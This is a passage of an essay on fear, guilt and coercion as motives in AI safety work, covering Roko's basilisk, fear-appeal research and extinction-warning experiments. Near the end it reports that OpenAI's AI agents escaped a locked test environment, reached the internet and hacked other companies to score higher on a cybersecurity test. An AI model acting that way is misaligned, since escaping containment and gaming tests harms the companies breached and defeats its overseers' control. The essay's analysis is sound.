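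When asked what he would do if he woke up passionate about working in a soup kitchen and bored by GiveWell, Karnofsky said it would be a tough decision and that he "would have a real chance of opting for the soup kitchen". So people motivated by excitement can easily quit too, whenever something else becomes more interesting. In 2010 a commenter on Roko's first post similarly said that he worked on philosophical questions that interested him and happened to be relevant to Friendly AI, rather than on Friendly AI as such. People like that can do excellent work, but a field can't rely on them to do the dull parts.

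Nate Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, called guilt an "unhealthy and inefficient" source of motivation in *Replacing guilt* (2015), which he posted as So8res. He said it was common among effective altruists. Some people he knew felt guilty about an evening of television and worked furiously the next day. Others felt guilty whenever they stopped before they were exhausted.

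In his series, Soares compares guilt to a threat. A man who vows to break the legs of anyone who steals his food may never have to do it, because the vow keeps thieves away. If he makes the same vow about anyone who looks at him oddly, he will be fighting every day. Guilt likewise works best when it keeps us from ever doing the thing we would feel guilty about. Someone who feels guilty every week about the same failing is carrying out the threat without changing her behaviour, and the guilt makes it harder for her to work. Soares thought this led to bursts of productivity followed by depression, and that people got less done overall than they would at a steady pace.

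Soares based his advice on his own experience and that of people he knew, not on measurements. Three people told him that he had broken their motivation, including one who could no longer force himself to work. Soares replied that this was partly intended, and that he meant to replace guilt with something better. His replacement included desperation, which *Replacing Guilt* lists among three "dubious virtues" that he found crucial to healthy motivation, though he warned that each could easily become a vice.

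A LessWrong commenter went further and treated moral guilt as a kind of basilisk, in which the dangerous idea is that you are murdering everyone you don't try to save. Someone who believes this may be consumed by guilt over every moment not spent helping. The idea doesn't depend on a superintelligence or decision theory, and altruists are the most exposed to it.

Obligation also has defenders. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that you ought to save a child from drowning in a shallow pond if you can, even if it ruins your clothes, and that giving to prevent distant deaths is a duty for the same reason. The duty holds even if you find the rescue boring, so a sense of duty can keep people going when they don't feel the excitement Karnofsky describes.

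Luisa Rodriguez, who interviews guests for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said in a conversation recorded in June 2026 that she was still drawn to the idea that being afraid was "proportionate to the truth". If everyone on Earth might die within a decade, feeling calm can seem like a failure to grasp the situation. She admitted that fear also appealed to her because she expected it, along with guilt, to make her work as hard as she would like.

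Rodriguez's guest, the entrepreneur and self-help author Spencer Greenberg, asked her how much fear she would choose to feel if she could set it with a dial. She said she would turn it down a long way, though not to zero. Greenberg didn't tell her that the danger was exaggerated. A therapist might ask an anxious client to weigh the evidence for her worry, but people in this field have usually done so already and concluded that the problem is serious.

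Rodriguez's answer separates whether fear is a fitting response to a danger from whether it helps someone deal with that danger. A pilot whose engine has failed has every reason to be terrified, but terror may make it harder for her to land the plane. Her view is a good reply to anyone who calls fear of AI irrational, but it doesn't show that more fear would produce better work.

### What people in the field report

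Greenberg's team surveyed people working on existential risk, animal welfare, AI and similar causes, and he presented the results on 80,000 Hours in 2026. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. Most were 25 to 45 years old and had spent less than ten years in the field. The median person ticked six psychological difficulties from a list.

The most common difficulty was trouble switching off from work (68%), followed by impostor syndrome (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). Just over half (52%) said their difficulties hurt their productivity at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

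Fear of death was selected by 22% of respondents and guilt by more than twice as many, so their distress seems to have at least as much to do with failing other people as with dying. This supports only a loose inference about motive, because the survey asked what people found hard about the work, not why they did it. Someone can feel guilty every day and still work mainly out of concern for others.

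The figures also don't measure how common these problems are among AI safety workers. Greenberg reported how many people answered but not how many his team had invited, so the response rate is unknown. People who were struggling may have been more willing to take part, while those who had already burned out and left were probably harder to reach. The sample also included people from other causes.

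It is also unclear whether thinking about extinction is what wears people down. In a *Nature* survey of about 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns, and most of them were not working to prevent a global catastrophe. Many newcomers to AI safety move between short fellowships and temporary grants, as young academics do, which would be stressful in any subject.

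*What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, an account of a summer among researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area, gives some reason to think that the stakes add to the strain. A senior programme manager suggested that people burn out even without especially long hours because they find it hard to justify stopping. One newcomer burned out quickly and went back towards a more conventional career. That person worked, ate and lived among people who talked about AI, and already had trouble separating work from private life, so it is hard to say how much the moral stakes contributed.

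Greenberg distinguishes "dirty fuel", such as harsh self-criticism, from "clean fuel", such as enjoyment or working with friends. He accepts that dirty fuel often works, which is why people are afraid to give it up, but thinks the psychological harm it does can make it unsustainable. The survey is consistent with this, but confirming it would require comparing how long people with different motives stay and how much they get done.

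People's accounts of their own motives are also unreliable. Rodriguez told Greenberg that she had always thought she worked hard purely for impact, but on reflection she noticed that she also wanted people to admire her and her manager to think well of her. If someone who has thought this carefully about her motives can miss one, answers to a questionnaire asking people why they work on AI safety would leave out a good deal too.

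### The best case for fear

Fear motivates people quickly. A researcher who learns on Thursday that her company will release a dangerous model on Friday needs to act that night, so her motivation doesn't have to be sustainable. Greenberg agrees that fear prepares people for short bursts of drastic action, and objects only to living in that state for years. His grandfather feared that the Nazis would take over the world, and fought them.

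Fear can also motivate people who aren't altruists. Appeals to concern for future generations won't move someone who doesn't care about them, but she may still want to live. Batson's experiment is good evidence for this. Among the women who felt little for Elaine, more than three times as many helped when it was hard to leave as when it was easy. A field that needs votes or money from the general public can't insist that its supporters act from altruism.

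Fear can coexist with concern for others. Of the women who felt close to Elaine, 82% helped when they also had a selfish reason to do so, which doesn't suggest that the selfish reason had replaced their concern for her. A parent who runs into the road after a child is both frightened and loving, and it would be odd to attribute the act to only one of those feelings. Some respondents to Greenberg's survey said that starting concrete work had made them less anxious, so fear may lead a person to start working on a problem and then fade, while she continues for other reasons.

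This case is much stronger for some fears than for others. The women watching Elaine knew exactly what would end their discomfort, and half of them had no other way to end it. A person afraid of Roko's AI can't tell whether any gift would make her safe, and she can escape her fear at any moment by deciding that the argument is wrong.

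## Is it right to frighten people into helping?

A doctor tells a man that his cough may be lung cancer and that he should have a scan this week. An extortionist tells a shopkeeper that her shop will burn down unless she pays him $1,000 by Friday. A messenger takes the extortionist's demand to the shop next door. A colleague tells you about a gangster who attacks anyone who has heard of him and hasn't paid him. You hadn't heard of him before, so she put you in danger by telling you.

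The man with the cough may be the most frightened of the four listeners, yet he has the best reason to be grateful. Causing fear therefore can't be what makes extortion wrong. Someone who repeats the punishment argument is most like the messenger and the colleague, whose behaviour is harder to judge.

### Who is coercing whom?

Most modern work on coercion starts from a 1969 essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his definition. P coerces Q into not doing A if and only if:

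1. P wants to keep Q from doing A.
2. P tells Q something.
3. What P says is that if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less attractive to Q than not doing it.
4. Q finds this credible.
5. Q doesn't do A.
6. Part of Q's reason is to make that consequence less likely.

If A stands for keeping the $1,000 and the shopkeeper pays out of fear, the extortionist meets every condition. The doctor doesn't meet the third, because he won't be giving anyone cancer. The difference matters in practice because coercion invalidates consent, as the philosopher Maximilian Kiener explains in *Coercion*. The shopkeeper never validly agreed to hand over her money, but the patient did agree to his scan.

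A speaker can even cause the harm and still be giving a warning. *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout on Nozick's essay, describes his example of an employer who tells workers that he will close the business if they vote for a union. He is threatening them if he would rather stay open and commits himself to closing only to scare them, but warning them if he would prefer to close anyway and mentions it only to inform them. The disputed case is an employer who would close anyway but announces it because he hopes to change the vote. Nozick thought that a teacher who tries to make a lazy student work harder by telling him he is going to fail is giving a warning, because his work would earn a fail whether or not she wanted to discourage laziness.

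If Nozick is right, wanting to change someone's behaviour doesn't turn a warning into a threat, so the doctor can hope to scare his patient into having a scan without threatening him. The same goes for the head of an AI company who warns that AI could kill everyone. He may be helping to create the danger, which is a serious complaint against him, but he isn't planning to kill people to make them obey him.

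Whether the messenger is threatening or warning the shopkeeper depends on what he can do and why he came. Nozick's fuller definition of a threat includes someone who will have the harm brought about, so a gang boss who sends others to light the fire is still making a threat. A messenger who collects for the gang, and can report a refusal to the boss, is part of that threat. A neighbour who overheard the plan and wants the shopkeeper to call the police is only warning her, even if he repeats the demand word for word. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* contrasts accounts that focus on the coercer with accounts that explain coercion by how the victim's situation changes. Looking at the speaker helps here, because the collector and the neighbour might look the same to the shopkeeper at first.

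Someone who repeats the punishment argument is nearly always like the neighbour. She has no power over the future AI and doesn't claim any, so she doesn't meet the third condition and isn't coercing anyone, even if she hopes to frighten people into donating.

People who expected to design the AI would be in a different position. If they told donors that their AI would punish anyone who held back, and chose that design to bring in money, they would be threatening those donors. Nozick held that a successful bluff also coerces, so the threat could be coercive even if they could never build the AI. The Singularity Institute hoped to design a superintelligence, which is one reason the unsupported rumour that it used the basilisk to raise money was such a serious accusation.

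It is less clear whether the AI itself would be coercing anyone. It fails the second condition because it never tells anyone what it will do, and people only guess. Nozick treated silent deterrence separately, where someone makes no threat but arranges matters so that the bad consequences of an act are obvious. The handout suggests that a victim could still complain of being forced if the other party arranged the consequences to stop him.

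A milder AI might torture no one but leave people who hadn't helped out of the good life it gave everyone else. Nozick discussed a similar case, in which a slave owner who beats his slave every day offers to skip a beating if the slave does some task. This proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick chose the second comparison because the slave would prefer what ought to happen. People who think a benevolent AI owes something to everybody would likewise call the exclusion a threat, while people who think it owes them nothing would call a place in its paradise an offer.

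Alan Wertheimer, whose book on coercion is now the standard starting point, adds that a threat is coercive only if the victim has no reasonable choice except to give in. A shopkeeper threatened with arson may have no other reasonable choice, but someone frightened by the punishment argument can reasonably ignore it.

### Deception and pressure

The doctor could do wrong without coercing anyone. If the chance of cancer is one in twenty and he says it is nearly certain, he is lying, and the man will decide based on false information even if the scan does him good. Someone who sincerely believes the punishment argument isn't lying when she repeats it. But if she knows the main objections and leaves them out because they would make the argument less frightening, she is deceiving her listener.

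Even an accurate message can bypass a person's judgement. A doctor might show a patient photographs of tumours, then hand him a consent form while he is still shaking. The photographs are accurate, but the patient hasn't had a chance to think. In *Improving fear appeal ethics*, Williams reports that critics call fear appeals manipulative and exploitative, and object that they expose people to offensive images against their will.

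The punishment argument puts unusual pressure on judgement because, if it is right, thinking about the AI in detail gives the AI a reason to punish you. A person who believes this has a motive not to examine the reasoning closely, even though doing so is the thing most likely to free him from it. The man with the cough can get a second opinion without making himself any more ill.

### Yudkowsky's case for keeping quiet

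The colleague who mentioned the gangster may have told the truth and left you plenty of time to think, but she was wrong to put you in danger for no reason. Yudkowsky made this complaint about Roko in a Reddit comment, which the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers, reproduces in its article on the basilisk. He considered all such ideas "pure infohazards", which could only hurt the people who thought about them. Since nobody gained from hearing the idea, he thought spreading it was "a crappy thing to do" whether or not it was true.

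The reasoning is easy to write down. Let *B* be the good that comes of telling someone, *q* the chance that the idea harms them, and *D* the size of the harm. Telling them is worthwhile only if

*B* > *q* × *D*.

The doctor passes easily, because *B* includes a good chance of saving the man's life. If *B* is zero, spreading the idea can be justified only if *q* is also zero.

Yudkowsky also blamed Roko by Roko's own standards, because Roko thought the threat might work and published it anyway. Someone who aims a gun at a crowd and pulls the trigger, believing it is loaded, has acted terribly even if the gun is empty. Yudkowsky compared such people to the villains of David Langford's story "BLIT", who use computer guidance to paint the deadly image on walls so that they never have to look at it.

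Yudkowsky's claim that the truth doesn't matter holds only if *B* is zero, and it probably wasn't. Some readers enjoy the puzzle or learn some decision theory from it. The benefits are small, but if the threat is as improbable as he thought, the harm is equally improbable. He could reply that *D* is so terrible that even a minute chance of it outweighs these benefits. That reply would be awkward for him, because by the same reasoning, known as Pascal's mugging, frightened people should obey the basilisk.

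His case is stronger if *D* includes ordinary distress. The Alignment Forum lists triggers for anxiety disorders among the information hazards that affect individuals. A person can lose months of sleep over a punishment that will never happen, so even someone who thinks the argument is nonsense has a reason not to raise it with an anxious friend.

Roko wanted to change the plan for Friendly AI, and he could have answered that if the plan was as dangerous as he said, his warning might have protected a great many people. But only the few people working on the design needed to hear it, and he could have written to them privately. By posting the idea on a public forum, he exposed all its readers to whatever risk there was.

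### Silence and refutation

LessWrong's ban kept refutations of the basilisk off the forum as well as the threat itself. In principle, Yudkowsky defended an even stricter rule: experts on a dangerous idea should never discuss it, even to explain why a particular version fails.

This advice is cruel to someone who already believes the idea. He has to take the experts' word that he is safe, and their refusal to explain may convince him that he isn't. Explaining the objections to him has a large *B* because it may end his fear, and it adds little danger because he has already heard the threat.

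Yudkowsky's case applies best to people who have never come across the idea, while the case for refutation applies best to those who have. The two conflict only when the same words reach both groups. A published rebuttal will frighten a few newcomers, but most people who search for the basilisk by name have presumably heard of it. It seems better to leave the rebuttal where they can find it, without pressing it on anyone else, than to ban the topic or run a publicity campaign.

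Bostrom writes in his paper on information hazards that in many cases "the best response is no response". Leaving Roko's post alone might have avoided the Streisand effect. The Alignment Forum article is cautious about drawing general lessons from this single, unusual case.

### Does it matter why people help?

Suppose a frightening message is accurate and does lead people to give. Some philosophers would still find something missing in what those people do.

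In his lecture *The Will to Believe*, the American philosopher William James objected to Pascal's wager. Pascal had advised doubters to take holy water and have masses said until belief came. James thought that a faith adopted after such a mechanical calculation would "lack the inner soul of faith's reality". He added that if we were God, we would probably take particular pleasure in refusing such believers their reward.

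That last remark doesn't apply well to Roko's AI, which wants to exist sooner and can use a frightened donor's money as well as anyone else's. The first remark does apply to people who try to make themselves believe in the AI because disbelief seems dangerous. They would have adopted the belief for its benefits, without any new evidence.

James also explained why a wager persuades some people and not others. He imagined a letter from the Mahdi, the redeemer whom many Muslims expect, promising infinite happiness to those who accept him and darkness to those who don't. The letter follows Pascal's logic, but it would not persuade James's audience, because to them the Mahdi was a "dead" hypothesis, one they felt no tendency to act on. For someone who already half believes, James conceded, Pascal's argument can be "a regular clincher". The punishment argument is a dead hypothesis for most people.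 It was most likely to persuade members of a forum who already expected superintelligence and took copies of their own minds seriously.

James defended the right to believe without proof, but only when the choice is a live one, matters a great deal, can't be avoided, and can't be settled by the intellect. The published objections to the punishment argument are intellectual grounds for rejecting it, so his defense doesn't seem to apply to it.

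Immanuel Kant set a stricter standard in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*. He describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, even a child, because it is good for business. The shopkeeper does what duty requires, but his act has no moral worth because he doesn't do it from duty. Kant also thought prudence unreliable. Someone who tells the truth only from fear of the consequences has no reason to keep telling it when a lie would be safe and profitable.

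Kant thought that helping others out of fear has no true moral worth, and he said the same of helping because one enjoys making them happy. He did think the second deserves praise and encouragement. By his standard, many of the women who took electric shocks in Elaine's place in Batson's experiment would have done nothing of true moral worth, even if they acted purely from sympathy.

Kant argues in the *Critique of Practical Reason* that if we could prove God's existence, people would obey the moral law, but mostly out of fear. He compares them to puppets, which gesture well but have no life in them. Similarly, if a superintelligence could prove that it was going to punish ungenerous people, donations would rise, but nobody could tell whether the donors were any kinder.

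Kant allowed fear a temporary role. He thought an "uncultivated or degraded mind" might need to be frightened with the prospect of loss before it could respond to duty, as a toddler needs leading-strings to walk. The teacher should then take the strings away. On this view, a campaigner could use a frightening fact to get people's attention but shouldn't depend on keeping them afraid.

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, care much less about all this. In *Intentions, Not Motives, Matter*, Mill writes that a man who saves someone from drowning does what is morally right even if he hopes to be paid for it. His motive affects what we should think of him, but not whether the rescue was right. Likewise, the people who benefit from a frightened donor's gift have no reason to wish she had kept her money.

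Mill distinguished motive from intention. A tyrant who saves his enemy from drowning in order to torture him performs a different act from an ordinary rescuer, because he intends the torture. Similarly, someone who backs a reckless AI project so that its builders will protect her is doing something different from someone who funds safety research, and a consequentialist can condemn her act.

Mill's reply is convincing about a single gift. Over a lifetime of giving, Kant's worry about prudence matters more, because a frightened donor may stop once she feels safe, which makes the results worse too. A consequentialist also has to count the fear itself as a harm.

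### The quarrel over frightening health campaigns

People who design health campaigns have argued for decades over the harm of frightening people. In *Fear appeals in social marketing*, Hastings, Stead and Webb (2004) criticise the heavy use of fear in advertising that promotes healthy behaviour. They point out that laboratory experiments rely too much on students and force people to look at messages they might otherwise avoid. The few studies of real campaigns have usually found weaker effects, along with unintended harm.

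Hastings and colleagues worry that fear campaigns may make the people most at risk chronically anxious and people outside the target group complacent. An advertisement about heavy smokers, for example, might reassure someone who smokes three cigarettes a day. Fear campaigns can also widen social inequality, because people who respond tend to be better off and better educated than those who don't. A campaign could therefore improve the average outcome while only worrying the people who most needed help. They suggest praising good behaviour or using humour instead.

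The same problem arises with any frightening message about AI, because someone who frightens two people equally treats them very differently if one can do far less about it. A machine-learning researcher who hears the message can change what she works on, while a retired bus driver may be just as afraid but can only write to a politician and perhaps give a little money.

Shame is a separate harm. Kiener describes a scheme in El Paso, where researchers put mirrors inside shopping carts to make shoppers more aware of their weight while buying food. The philosopher Caloia argues that the shame this causes obese people could be bad enough to make the mirrors coercive. Nozick would disagree, since nobody is threatening the shoppers, but the mirrors could hurt and stigmatise them even if they aren't coercive.

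In *The ethicality of using fear for social advertising*, Arthur and Quester (2003) tested anti-smoking messages on about 250 students at the University of Adelaide. The students could consider fear appeals unethical even in a good cause. They judged threats to social standing to be more unethical and less frightening than threats to health. But how ethical a message seemed wasn't necessarily related to whether it changed their intentions, so campaigners can't assume that the people they persuade approve of their methods.

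Some critics would rule out using fear altogether. Clinical Correlations' *Ethical Considerations on the Use of Fear in Public Health Campaigns* describes a duty-based view that causing anxiety and distress is wrong, whatever society gains from it. Taken literally, this would forbid the doctor from telling his patient about the possible cancer unless he could do so without alarming the patient. The view is more plausible as a rule against frightening people more than the facts require.

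The best defence of a frightening message starts with the example of a doctor warning a patient. If the danger is real and the doctor describes it accurately, fear is a fitting response, and the patient would have good reason to be angry if the doctor had kept quiet to spare his feelings. The patient may want to have a scan, see his children or put his affairs in order, and he can't choose among these without knowing about the danger. This defence covers fear that comes from understanding the facts, but not the use of photographs chosen to make him panic or repeated reminders after he has understood.

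### When a frightening message is permissible

These views disagree about the value of motives and about how much distress a good result can justify. Leaving aside a literal ban on causing anxiety, they can all accept a frightening message under the following conditions:

- The speaker has good evidence of the danger and is honest about how likely it is.
- She isn't threatening to cause the harm, or to have someone else cause it, in order to get her way.
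- The listener was already in danger, or others were, and knowing about it lets him do something useful or make a decision he would want to make.
- She tells him what he can do, and gives him time to check what she says and the freedom to refuse.
- She causes no more fear than the facts require, and doesn't rely on keeping him afraid.

The doctor and the neighbour who overheard the extortionist can meet all of these conditions. The colleague can't, because there was no danger to you until she spoke. Someone who uses the punishment argument to get donations fails the first condition, since nobody has good evidence that such an AI will exist. Someone isn't frightening a friend into anything by explaining the argument to him when he already lies awake over it and showing him why the threat is empty.

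## Do warnings that AI could kill everyone move people, and at what cost?

People who campaign for AI alignment hardly ever threaten anyone with punishment. When they appeal to fear in public, they warn that AI could kill everyone. Researchers have run experiments on that warning, but nobody seems to have done so for the punishment argument. In 2026, several real incidents with AI systems were also a less controlled test of the warning.

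### What the 2025 book asks of its readers

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, warns that everyone on Earth will die if any group, anywhere, builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and the current understanding of AI. The book's website states the warning in *March to Stop Superintelligence*, where the march's organisers add that they "do not mean that as hyperbole". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with nearly all of this in his *Book Review*, but he puts "probably" before "dies".

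*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about superintelligence, not the AI systems people use now. Huntington (2026), reviewing the book for family doctors, summarises its prediction that superintelligence will arrive through companies giving AI the job of developing more advanced AI.

They propose an international treaty banning the development of superintelligence, and *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* outlines a draft. Under it, governments would gather the expensive chips that train and run large AIs into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision.

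According to Witte's account of fear appeals, a frightened reader needs to believe both that the remedy works and that she can carry it out. A treaty that every country enforced might well work, but she can't sign one herself. The website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* invites her to march in Washington. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants governments to halt work on the most advanced AI systems, has a page of the same name that lists public readings of the book in several countries, where people could learn more and start speaking up for a treaty.

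A man who gets a leaflet about bowel cancer can take the test on his own, but a marcher achieves something only if many other people march too, politicians pay attention, and rival governments agree to the same terms. So the book describes a remedy that might work, but each reader can do only a little to bring it about.

Few people have taken up the offer. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* reports that a little over 1,000 people had committed to the march at last check. De Simone, in *A future worth fighting for*, describes a PauseAI rally outside the US Capitol that drew close to 100 people. Around the same time, dozens of volunteers from 18 states met their representatives in Congress. Meeting a representative is a better task for a frightened person than marching, because one constituent can do it in an afternoon and the representative has a vote in Congress.

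### What extinction headlines do to people's beliefs

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments on these warnings. The experiments tested a common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

They ran three online studies in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, plus 1,500 Britons. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a danger to humanity's existence. Other groups read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the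 harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. The last column gives results from the third study, which repeated the questions with 4,800 new participants. An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for running many tests.

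| What people rated | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's capability to cause existential harm** (1 to 5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| **AI's capability to cause immediate harm** (1 to 5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| **Likelihood of immediate harm** (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| **Impact of immediate harm** (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made catastrophe seem more possible by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, which is modest but a fair amount for a few minutes' reading. When people gave the same rating on a ten-point scale in the third study, the effect was no longer significant after correction.

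Only one result suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance and didn't reappear in the larger third study. In every group, people still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

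So reading about extinction doesn't seem to make individuals worry less about AI's present harms. It might still draw governments' and funders' attention away from them, since time a minister spends on superintelligence can't go to biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between these effects on individuals and institutions, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can push documented harms out of view. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the concern about institutions largely unsupported too, since attention to present harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. That is decent evidence against a large effect, but attention to present harms could have grown faster without talk of extinction.

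People who know the subject may be harder to move. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that AI experts' concern rose slightly after they read articles about AI safety, but the data weren't strong enough to show that the articles caused the increase.

### From agreeing to acting

People readily say that extinction matters. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) collects polls that used the same wording. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed, and in 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. But agreeing requires nothing of respondents, and the statement doesn't mention any law they might dislike.

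Far fewer experiments have measured policy support or action. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants whether they supported regulating AI and invited some to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the main text of their article covers only the risk ratings.

A British trial comes closer. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act on each. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology entrepreneur, reports the scores, from highest to lowest: 100 for environmental harm, 58 for job losses, 38 for damage to relationships, and 14 for human extinction.

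These scores are hard to interpret. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the Lab rescaled its results. If so, a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act, or that the environment moved people seven times as much. The post doesn't give effect sizes to compare with the *d* of 0.29 for fear appeals in general. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, which is a better measure than stated willingness, but the post doesn't break down the signatures by harm or show how many people would have signed without reading anything.

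The trial is probably large enough to trust its ranking. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal for experiments of this kind, planned eight versions of the message. If the Lab kept to that number and showed each person one version, about 430 people saw each, enough to detect differences of roughly *d* = 0.2. The gap between first and last place is unlikely to be due to chance, although neighbouring harms might easily swap places in a repeat.

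The entrepreneur thinks people outside the laboratory behave the same way. PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, drew around 300 people. At about the same time, a petition in one small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures against a planned data centre and stopped the project.

This comparison is unfair to PauseAI, because signing a petition takes a minute and attending a protest takes most of a day. But the Pennsylvanians also had a much more practical remedy, because they knew which officials would decide and what to ask of them, and they could win without China's agreement. If PauseAI had asked Londoners to stop one building on their own street, more of them might have come, even if the placards still warned of extinction.

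Trippenbach and colleagues, in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), likewise want campaigners to talk to the public about harms that affect people directly, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, as a route to regulation. The entrepreneur offers a precedent from Britain. After the schoolgirl Molly Russell died, a coroner attributed her death partly to harmful content online, and her father's campaign contributed to an Online Safety Act that covered far more than the material she had seen. The case is encouraging, but he chose it because it succeeded. People who block a data centre because of their water bills may stop campaigning once they win, and the company may build it in the next county.

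The extinction warning has worked better on people in power than on the public. According to the same post, a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used it to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. Nobody has compared how legislators respond to different messages, so a team that talked about jobs might have persuaded just as many. Still, the contrast with the public fits Witte's idea that frightened people act when there is something they can do, since a legislator who believes the warning can propose an amendment the following week.

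Repeating the warning hasn't obviously made the public more worried either. The Seismic Foundation surveyed over 10,000 people in five countries and, according to the post, found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. People may have grown tired of the warning, or two years of harmless chatbots may have reassured them.

### The climate study

Climate campaigners have argued about using alarm for much longer, and psychologists have tested climate messages on a much larger scale. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A control group read a passage of literature.

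A message meant to arouse negative emotions about climate change increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1% over the control group, more than any other message did. There was a 94% chance that the true effect lay between 9.8% and 14.6%.

The researchers also gave people a boring task. Participants could search pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and the researchers paid to plant a real tree for each page finished, up to eight. No message increased the number of pages people finished. The alarming message appeared to reduce it, as did three others, including the one that had increased policy support the most, which had participants write a letter to a member of a future generation.

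People frightened about the climate were therefore more willing to press "share" but less willing to do dull work that would help. Fear may not be the reason, because the messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest and may have left people less time to plant. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five messages increased planting, including one about the agreement among scientists but not the alarming one. Some of the reductions remained, so time explains at most part of the pattern.

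The result should make campaigners wary of counting shares and views as success, but it may not apply directly to AI. The participants already believed in climate change, scoring 85.7 out of 100 on average, and the messages worked mainly on people who weren't sceptical. Far fewer people are convinced that AI might kill them. An alarming message could have more effect when people haven't yet thought about the danger, or none if they don't believe in it.

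The tasks also differ. Participants knew that each page of numbers they completed would fund one tree, and the alarming message still didn't make them work harder. A letter to a politician about superintelligence has a much less certain result, which might make alarm even less useful. But a treaty depends on a great many people talking about the problem, and alarm did increase sharing.

*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a later contest between climate messages, reports that telling people their carbon footprint, which major environmental bodies recommend, did not change what they did. This supports testing messages instead of guessing which will work. Cathy Rogers of the Social Change Lab told Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that AI campaigners could still learn from the climate movement, since both deal with things "too terrifying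 to contemplate". The climate movement responded partly by connecting the distant danger to nearby ones, such as traffic fumes.

### The summer of 2026

In the first half of 2026, the warnings seemed to be losing their audience. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published a 38-page essay in January about the "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage. In June he complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were moving far too slowly for the technology. More than 30,000 people had signed a letter in 2023 demanding a pause in AI development, but in March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) introduced an interview with Soares by remarking that everyone else had moved on.

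On 21 July, OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He paused training of the company's models and later said that AI developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare.

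A week after the admission, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported this as a demand to slow down. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) more accurately describes it as a request for the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary.

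Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an open letter from employees of frontier AI labs. The letter opens with the hope of a "dramatically better future", followed by the companies' belief that they may soon automate AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz, who has warned for years that AI could cause human extinction, said it raised his hopes that humanity would survive.

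Amodei went further in September with an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and working towards global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed with him and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. But Axios reported that within days President Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. At the end of the month, Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as a promise by the companies to police themselves.

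The breach explains the letter's timing better than the warnings do. The letter appeared seven days after OpenAI's admission, whereas Yudkowsky had been giving his warning for well over a decade and the book had been out for most of a year. The organisers may have started collecting signatures earlier, though, and the signatories also had a reason for concern that outsiders lacked, since they could see at work how close their employers were to automating research.

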